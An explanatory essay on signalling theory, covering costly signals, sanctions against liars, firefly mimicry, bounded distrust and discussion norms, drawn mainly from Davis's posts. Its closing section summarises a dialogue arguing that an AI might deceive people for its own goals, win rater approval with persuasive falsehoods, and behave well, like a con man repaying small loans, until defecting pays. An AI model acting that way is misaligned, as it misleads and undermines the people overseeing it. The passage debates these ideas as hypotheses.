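Other animals can impose the sudden rise in cost that physiology often can't. Male sparrows' black throat patches indicate dominance and cost very little to grow. A rival can test a bird's dominance by coming closer or starting a fight, and sparrows attack birds whose patches exaggerate it. (Lachmann and colleagues call this classic example somewhat contentious.) Chisausky and colleagues give a similar case in paper wasps, where weak wasps with the facial markings of strong fighters suffer more aggression. A peahen can't test a mate's genetic quality this way, because it shows only later, in how well the offspring do. Lachmann and colleagues therefore predict low-cost signals where interests coincide or receivers can verify the signal, and costly ones elsewhere.

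They argue that human language has to work more like the sparrow's patch than the peacock's tail. Imagine a language with six words, "goat", "rabbit", "apple", "one", "two" and "three", which people use to ask a relative for food. To stop someone who needs one goat from asking for two, the word "two" would have to take a lot of effort to say. But then asking for two apples wouldn't be worth the effort for anyone. Listeners, by contrast, can punish a speaker based on the whole sentence and whether it was true, so the words themselves can be easy to say and people can combine them freely. Davis therefore says that social sanctions separate the design of a language from the mechanism that enforces it.

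The sanctions needed to deter a lie depend on how much the speaker gains from it and how likely listeners are to detect it. Suppose a false claim gains the speaker *g*, listeners detect it with probability *d*, and they then impose a penalty *P*. The speaker expects to lose by lying when *d* × *P* is greater than *g*. If *g* is 100 and listeners catch half of all lies, the penalty must exceed 200. If they catch one in a hundred, it must exceed 10,000.

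Listeners can't make up for poor detection just by raising the penalty, because they sometimes punish honest speakers by mistake. Let *e* be the chance of this, and suppose honest speakers also gain *g* from being believed. Honest speakers will stop speaking if *e* × *P* exceeds *g*, so the penalty must be above *g*/*d* and below *g*/*e*. This is the gazelle's condition again, with *e* × *P* as the cost of a true signal and *d* × *P* as the cost of a false one. If *g* is 100, *d* is 1/2 and *e* is 1/10, any penalty between 200 and 1,000 works. If listeners can't tell true claims from false ones, *d* equals *e*, so true and false signals cost the same and no penalty works.

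Davis remarks that sanctions work better for verifiable matters. A buyer can measure how many miles a used car gets to the gallon, but can hardly check whether the dealer sincerely thought it was a bargain. Lachmann and colleagues use the example of a dealer to argue that people punish harm more than falsehood. A buyer whose car gets 20 miles to the gallon will be angry if the dealer said 30, but probably won't mind if the dealer said 10, though that claim is just as false.

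Lachmann and colleagues expect people to return to costly displays when penalties fail, as might happen in one-time meetings, on matters nobody can check, or when a liar stands to gain more than the expected punishment would take away. They acknowledge that their argument doesn't explain why anyone would take the trouble to punish liars, when everyone benefits from honest speech whether or not they helped to enforce it.

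### Repeated dealings

Part of the answer may be that a listener can punish a liar by ignoring them, which takes no effort. Suppose being believed is worth *v* to the speaker at each meeting, and after each meeting there is a probability *r* that the two will meet again. If the listener discovers a lie and never believes the speaker again, the speaker's expected loss is *rv* + *r*²*v* + …, or *rv*/(1 − *r*). If *v* is 10 and a lie gains the speaker 50, the speaker does better to be honest when *r* is 0.9, because the expected loss is 90, but does better to lie when *r* is 0.8, because the expected loss is only 40.

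Silk, Kaldor and Boyd (2000), in *Cheap talk when interests conflict*, use a game-theory model to show that honest, low-cost signals can evolve between individuals with conflicting interests if they interact repeatedly. They also present evidence that female rhesus macaques use honest, low-cost calls to ease interactions in which their interests conflict. Even when interactions are repeated, listeners need some way to detect lies, since a listener who never learns of a lie has no reason to stop listening.

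### Does a penalty count as a signal cost?

The 2001 paper by Lachmann and colleagues doesn't contradict Davis's title, although its abstract states that "signal cost is unnecessary for honest signaling even when interests conflict". Lachmann and colleagues show that honest senders need not bear a cost. In all their examples, a sender who exaggerated would still lose more than it gained, and the same signal would have been less costly for a better sender.

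The title holds if "signal costs" include any consequences the sender faces for a false signal. Davis seems to intend this, writing that a convention only requires "that departing from it be costly". If the phrase means only the cost of producing a signal, the title is false, because ordinary speech among people who punish liars is a counterexample.

Researchers differ on what counts as a signal cost. Barker, Power and colleagues (2019), in *Content, Cost and Context*, include penalties that fall only on exposed deceivers, such as the dismissal of reporters whose stories prove unfounded. *How online misinformation works* (2025) likewise treats damage to a liar's reputation as part of costly signalling theory. Silk, Kaldor and Boyd, however, call a signal cheap talk even when the prospect of future dealings keeps it honest. Chisausky and colleagues argue that production costs and punishment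 support honesty in exactly the same way, which is a good reason to prefer the broader definition.

The broad sense of cost makes the title less informative. A commenter on the post pointed out that common interest is an opportunity cost of lying. In the Paul Revere game, a sexton who hung the wrong number of lanterns would lose the payoff of 8 he could have had. Davis's two conditions then become one, that lying must leave the sender worse off, which is close to the definition of an honest equilibrium. The two are still worth distinguishing because they fail in different circumstances. A penalty works only if someone can detect the lie, but the sexton has a reason to be honest even if nobody could ever catch him.

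Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025), in *A general signalling theory*, accept that signals are honest because deception is costly, but think that focusing on costs alone leaves out the benefits that senders weigh against them. They prefer the term "trade-offs", in which a sender gives up one thing to get another, and say that these must differ between kinds of sender. The term covers both punishment and the hungry chick's greater benefit from food. Chisausky and colleagues agree that the handicap principle is false as a claim about all honest signals, but defend the weaker hypothesis that differences in cost can keep signals honest in cases where honest senders also bear a substantial cost. Even then, they think cheats are deterred by the cost they would face themselves, not by the cost honest senders bear. Számadó and Bergstrom, who wrote the 2001 paper with Lachmann, are now on different sides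 of this dispute.

Much of the difference between the two accounts is in wording, but they also differ in substance on one point. Számadó, Zachar and Penn describe high-quality senders as getting a better return on what they invest in a signal. Chisausky and colleagues construct an example in which the senders who deserve the better response get a worse return at every signal strength, yet signals are still honest. In their account, honesty requires only that different kinds of sender do best with different signals.

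## What follows for lying, discussion norms and trust

If a signal means whatever it makes likely, a lie that everyone expects seems to stop being a lie. Davis raises this puzzle in *Maybe Lying Can’t Exist?!* and compares it to an executive's remark in *Moral Mazes*, a book about corporate managers. The executive wondered whether a lie is really a lie if everyone knows about it.

Davis starts by defining a signal as deceptive if it makes the receiver's beliefs less accurate and benefits the sender. Accuracy here is the logarithm of the probability the receiver gives to the true state. The second condition excludes accidents, because any signal can mislead once by bad luck, but one that benefits the sender whenever it misleads will recur.

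### Fireflies

Davis applies the definition to two invented species of firefly, one of which eats the other. A prey firefly is approaching an unexplored patch of forest. At first, only potential mates flash there, to show their presence. Then a mutant predator starts to imitate the flash. Biologists describe the same behavior in real species.

| What the patch contains | Before any signal | After a flash, no mimicry expected | After a flash, mimicry expected |
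|---|---|---|---|
| A mate | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| A predator | 1/6 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Nothing of interest | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

The first mimics clearly meet the definition of deception. A predator is present, its flash lowers the probability the prey assigns to a predator from 1/6 to 0, and the predator gets a meal. But suppose the prey population adapts. Mates are twice as common as predators and both now flash, so a flash means a mate with probability 2/3 and a predator with probability 1/3. When a predator flashes, the prey raises its probability of a predator from 1/6 to 1/3. The prey may still get eaten, but its belief about the true state has become more accurate, so the predator hasn't deceived it under the definition.

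Counting bits doesn't help. The mimicry raises the information that flashes carry about what the patch contains from 0.92 bits to 1 bit, because they now divide the possibilities exactly in half. But the information about whether a mate is there falls from 0.92 bits to 0.46.

The prey still has reason to approach as long as the harm from being eaten is less than twice the benefit of mating. If predators became as common as mates, approaching would be worthwhile only if the harm were less than the benefit. Otherwise, the prey would do better to ignore flashes altogether. Predators can therefore exploit the signal only while enough mates use it. Davis compares a lie to a hole, which can't exist without some material around it, and adds that a map with too much deception in it "collapses into noise and dust".

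Fallis and Lewis accept the odd result that the predator's flash seems deceptive but isn't. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher of biology whom Davis quotes, suspects that our judgements of deception don't rest on a single concept. Davis is less interested in the word "deceptive" than in why everyone wants to call the flash a mating signal, when "two-thirds mating, one-third luring prey" better describes the information it carries.

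Davis finds an answer in work by Skyrms and Jeffrey Barrett, who look only at the branches of the game where sender and receiver both gain if the receiver judges the situation correctly. In the firefly game, those are the branches with a mate, so the flash means "a mate is here". They call this the signal's propositional content, which can be true or false, and distinguish it from its informational content, which is how the signal changes the probabilities. A predator's flash is then false even when the receiver's probabilities are exactly right, so a signal can be a lie even if the receiver expects deception.

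This works well for fireflies because all the conflict is in one branch. It is harder to apply to Skyrms's three-state game, where the players want the same act only in state 3 and the disputed signal covers states 1 and 2. One commenter rejects the idea entirely, arguing that to the predator the flash means "I want to eat you", and that we should talk of claims only when agents model each other's minds. That may be right about the word "claim", but the predators' use of the flash still depends on mates using it, and not the other way around.

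### Expected lies that still work

Another commenter on the firefly post imagines a population in which 49% are good and say so, 49% are evil and admit it, and 2% are evil but claim to be good. If a stranger tells you they are good, the chance that they are rises from 49% to 49/51, or about 96%, because only good people and liars make that claim. A liar who wants your friendship will probably get it, even though you know exactly how many liars there are.

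Under Davis's starting definition, the answer here depends on how you divide up the states. If "evil liar" is one of the states, your belief about the true state has improved, because the probability that the stranger is an evil liar has risen from 2% to 3.9%. If the only states are "good" and "evil", the lie has misled you badly, because the probability of evil has fallen from 51% to 3.9%.

A third commenter gives a neater example. Someone is searching for an object that is equally likely to be north, south, east or west. Two-thirds of witnesses want to help and the rest want to hinder, and everyone knows this. The object is in the north, and a hostile witness says "south". The searcher's probability for north rises from 1/4 to 1/3, because a hostile witness would say "south" if the object were north. But the probability for south rises to 2/3, so the searcher walks directly away from the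 object.

The commenter concludes that the definition shouldn't depend only on the true state, since people act on all their probabilities together. A better test is whether the signal makes the receiver misjudge how well an act will turn out. The adapted prey passes Davis's accuracy test, but the flash doubles the value the prey expects from approaching, even though approaching this patch would be fatal.

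One objection to the 49% example is that strategic evil people would all lie. Everyone would then say yes, and the answer would tell you nothing. The response is that some evil people may be comfortable kicking puppies and still dislike lying. In the terms of the 2021 post, lying costs some evil people more than others. The honest ones keep the answer informative, which benefits the liars.

These examples also assume that everyone knows the true mix of senders, which is rarely true outside a model. A commenter who has worked through much of the same literature thinks human communication is usually far from equilibrium. If so, "everyone knows we're lying" is usually false, and it would be a poor excuse even if it were true. The executive's customers include people who haven't yet learned to discount what they hear, and most of the profit probably comes from them.

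### Information and steering

Davis applied the distinction to public institutions in the November 2021 comment on Martínez, who had argued that withholding a distinction can be part of a cooperative arrangement. The example is a health agency that decides what to tell the public about face masks based on how it wants people to behave. Its statements may have good effects, but Davis objects that they now serve to control the people who read them rather than to describe the world.

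The difference matters most to people whose situation the agency didn't have in mind. Someone who looks after a frail parent wants to know how well masks work in a small room, but a statement chosen to produce the right average behaviour in a crowd won't contain the answer.

One reply is that an agency that does this loses credibility. For example, suppose an agency advises on many measures, half of which work. It usually reports what it has found, but for a share *x* of the measures it says "this works" regardless, because it wants people to comply. A listener who can't tell which measures those are should believe "this works" with probability 1/(1 + *x*). That is 83% if the agency does this for one measure in five, and 62.5% if it does so for three in five.

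If people comply only when they are at least 75% sure, the agency can steer on up to a third of measures and they will still comply. If it steers more often than that, they stop complying with its honest advice too. The loss of credibility therefore limits how often the agency can steer, but an agency that stays within the limit can continue indefinitely, even if the public knows roughly how often it steers. This harms everyone who needed the honest advice to be more reliable than it now is.

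### Norms of discussion

The 2021 post says that sanctions against liars make complex language possible, and that people may fall back on costly signals for contentious matters that nobody can check. It gives no rules for how people should talk to each other, but it does defend the phrase "virtue signal". Davis points out that "signal" has its ordinary meaning there, as in a distress signal. A flare is evidence of danger if people fire flares only in emergencies. Likewise, a virtue signal is evidence of virtue if virtuous people are better at sending it.

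People mostly use "virtue signaling" as an accusation, and Davis's point makes it less cynical only where the costs and rewards of the signal line up with the virtue. Posting a slogan is about as easy for an insincere person as for a sincere one, so it shows very little. Giving up every weekend to volunteer is easier for someone who cares about the work, so it can separate the two. But it also attracts people who care mainly about praise, because they get a larger reward from it, and an observer may not be able to tell them from the sincere.

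Readers drew most of the argument's implications for discussion norms. One objects to Davis's description of communication as fragile and in need of careful maintenance. This reader argues that liars have existed for thousands of years, yet people still communicate straightforwardly most of the time, because lying works less well the more people do it. The reader compares uncertainty about meaning to temperature. Ordinary society runs at room temperature and functions well enough, while LessWrong is more like liquid nitrogen, which takes some effort to keep cold. On this reading, Davis wants liquid helium, and communication becomes fragile only at that temperature.

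Another reader replies that lying has become normal in particular institutions, and that catastrophe usually followed. The reader's examples are the O-ring seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger, the claims about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction, and Lysenkoism, the false theory of heredity that the Soviet state imposed on its biologists. The reader says one could count these catastrophes as part of the natural pressure against lying, but that people would understandably prefer a mechanism with less suffering and death.

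Both seem to be right, about different things. The objection fits the models, in which more lying makes listeners more sceptical until further lying no longer benefits the liar. This protects the language as a whole. The Challenger disaster, for example, didn't make the word "safe" meaningless to English speakers. But listeners only become more sceptical if they find out that they were misled, and in a large organisation they may find out too late. One group's reports can then stop reflecting the facts, even while everyone still understands every word.

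Some commenters doubt that much political speech should be called lying. Someone who posts that an election was stolen may mainly be announcing which side they support. One commenter quotes the blogger Curtis Yarvin, who argues that professing nonsense is better proof of loyalty than professing the truth, because anyone can believe the truth. This fits Davis's second condition, since an absurd statement costs an outsider more than a loyalist. The statement therefore gives reliable information about the speaker but none about the election. A forum that punishes false statements will also punish displays of loyalty, and loyalists are likely to treat this as an attack on their side.

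A more favourable reader compares the post to thermodynamics, which isn't a guide to building steam engines, though a good designer probably needs it. That seems a fair estimate of the post's practical value. It gives reasons to make claims checkable and to penalise false ones, but no guidance on how heavy the penalties should be, who should impose them, or what to do when moderators have interests of their own.

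### Trusting a source, and trusting those who vouch for it

Davis took up that last difficulty in *Conflict Theory of Bounded Distrust* (2023), a reply to the blogger Scott Alexander's essay *Bounded Distrust*. The essay opens with a liberal who distrusts Fox News and sees it report a mass shooting at Yankee Stadium, with live footage. Alexander thinks the liberal should believe the report, because Fox doesn't invent shootings. As Davis summarizes the essay, savvy people learn what kinds of dishonesty a source will engage in and mostly trust it about the rest, while clueless people grow more distrustful.

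Davis objects that this treats lies as a kind of natural noise that some people filter better than others, and leaves out what the lies are for. The main example comes from a paper on indirect speech by Pinker, Nowak and Lee. A driver at a traffic stop asks the police officer whether there is "some way we could take care of the ticket here". A corrupt officer will take the hint, while an honest one probably understands it just as well but can't prove attempted bribery in court.

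To see why the driver hints, suppose a ticket costs 100, a bribe 50 and an arrest 1,000. An open offer is better than paying the ticket only if the driver is at least about 95% sure that the officer is corrupt. A hint costs 50 with a corrupt officer and 100 with an honest one, so it is never worse than paying the ticket. The two officers are equally savvy but want different things, and the honest one needs clearer words to convince a court.

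Davis then applies the analysis to governments, using an example from Alexander's essay. When US Vice President Dan Quayle was defending the use of "revenue enhancements" to mean tax increases, he said that "no one was fooled". Davis argues that supporters and dissidents can both decode such a phrase, but that dissidents can act together only if each knows that the others have understood it too. Vague language prevents them from knowing this.

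Several readers thought the extension went too far. One pointed out that nobody needed the safety of numbers to vote against George Bush, so the tax example isn't a case of dissidents who fear a crackdown. The same reader noted that a regime's supporters usually see dissidents as enemies, contrary to Davis's closing claim that they see them as mistaken. Another reader compared Alexander's savvy news consumer to a baseball analyst. Minor-league statistics mislead if taken at face value, but they predict major-league performance well once the analyst adjusts them.

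The baseball comparison shows where the two sides disagree. Minor-league statistics, like Davis's rock, don't change in response to the analyst's adjustments. But a news organisation or a government may notice how its audience discounts its statements and adjust what it says. Bounded distrust works as long as the bounds don't move, which is likely when crossing them would seriously harm the source, as inventing a mass shooting would harm Fox.

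In the comments, Davis restated the argument without the politics. A broadcasts a claim, and B says that A wouldn't lie about that kind of thing. C then has to consider whether B is a good judge of A or an ally of A. This version is better, and its arithmetic is the same as in the health agency example. If C starts out 50% confident, and there is one chance in five that B would vouch for anything A says, B's word can raise C's confidence to 83% at most. Davis also conceded that political differences with Alexander might have contaminated the original presentation, and that the intuition linking "mistake" explanations with loyalty to those in power might be wrong.

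### Agents that don't share our conventions

Davis's 2024 dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* applies the question to artificial intelligence. One character, Doomimir, expects advanced AI to kill everyone, while the other, Simplicia, finds the evidence from existing systems more encouraging. Davis leaves their argument unresolved, ending the dialogue with a ringing doorbell just as Doomimir is about to produce his evidence.

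Doomimir claims that what people call deception is normal for any agent that isn't specifically coordinating with them to give certain signals a shared meaning. People who put out poisoned bait don't think they are lying to ants. A capable AI would likewise pursue its goals, and it wouldn't care if its plans involved producing sentences that people mistook for claims about the world.

In the signaling model, this is half right. Without a shared convention, an agent's output has no agreed meaning. But a lack of coordination doesn't produce deception by itself. An agent that gained nothing from anyone's beliefs would be like the rock, and observers could learn about whatever its output happened to correlate with. The ant bait deceives because the person who sets it benefits when ants mistake poison for food. Doomimir also needs the premise that a powerful AI's goals will often give it something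 to gain from human mistakes, which he argues for elsewhere in the dialogue.

Simplicia bases her answer on how developers make language models. When GPT-4 writes code on request, she says, it looks like a system generalising from its training in an ordinary way, not an agent that has decided obedience will serve its secret aims. She grants that training can go wrong. For example, a program trained to collect a coin at the right-hand edge of a video game level kept running right when the coin was somewhere else. But putting the coin in random places in a couple of percent of training rounds fixed this.

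Doomimir replies that training rewards whatever makes human raters press the thumbs-up button. This is Skyrms's process of trial and error, except that the sender's reward depends on whether the receiver approves rather than whether the receiver is right. Approval matches correctness on questions that raters can check, but on other questions a persuasive falsehood gets as much reward as the truth, and perhaps more.

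Simplicia's best evidence is an experiment with image classifiers. Researchers trained networks to recognise handwritten digits with twenty random labels for every correct one, and the networks still did well, provided the correct label was slightly more common than the most common wrong one. Likewise, a word can keep its meaning when most of its uses are false, as long as the errors are scattered. Doomimir worries that human raters will make the same errors as each other, because they tend to share blind spots. Simplicia admits that this sounds plausible as philosophy, but asks why it should lead to catastrophe rather than slightly worse performance.

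Simplicia and Doomimir also disagree about whether a test could reveal a hidden difference in goals. Simplicia says that such a difference must show up in behaviour under some conditions. Doomimir compares a well-behaved AI to a con man who borrows $5 and pays it back in the hope of a larger loan. Honest borrowers repay too, so repayment doesn't distinguish them from the con man. A loan would do so only if it were large enough that he did better by keeping the money than by waiting for the next loan, and the lender would have to be able to afford to lose that much.
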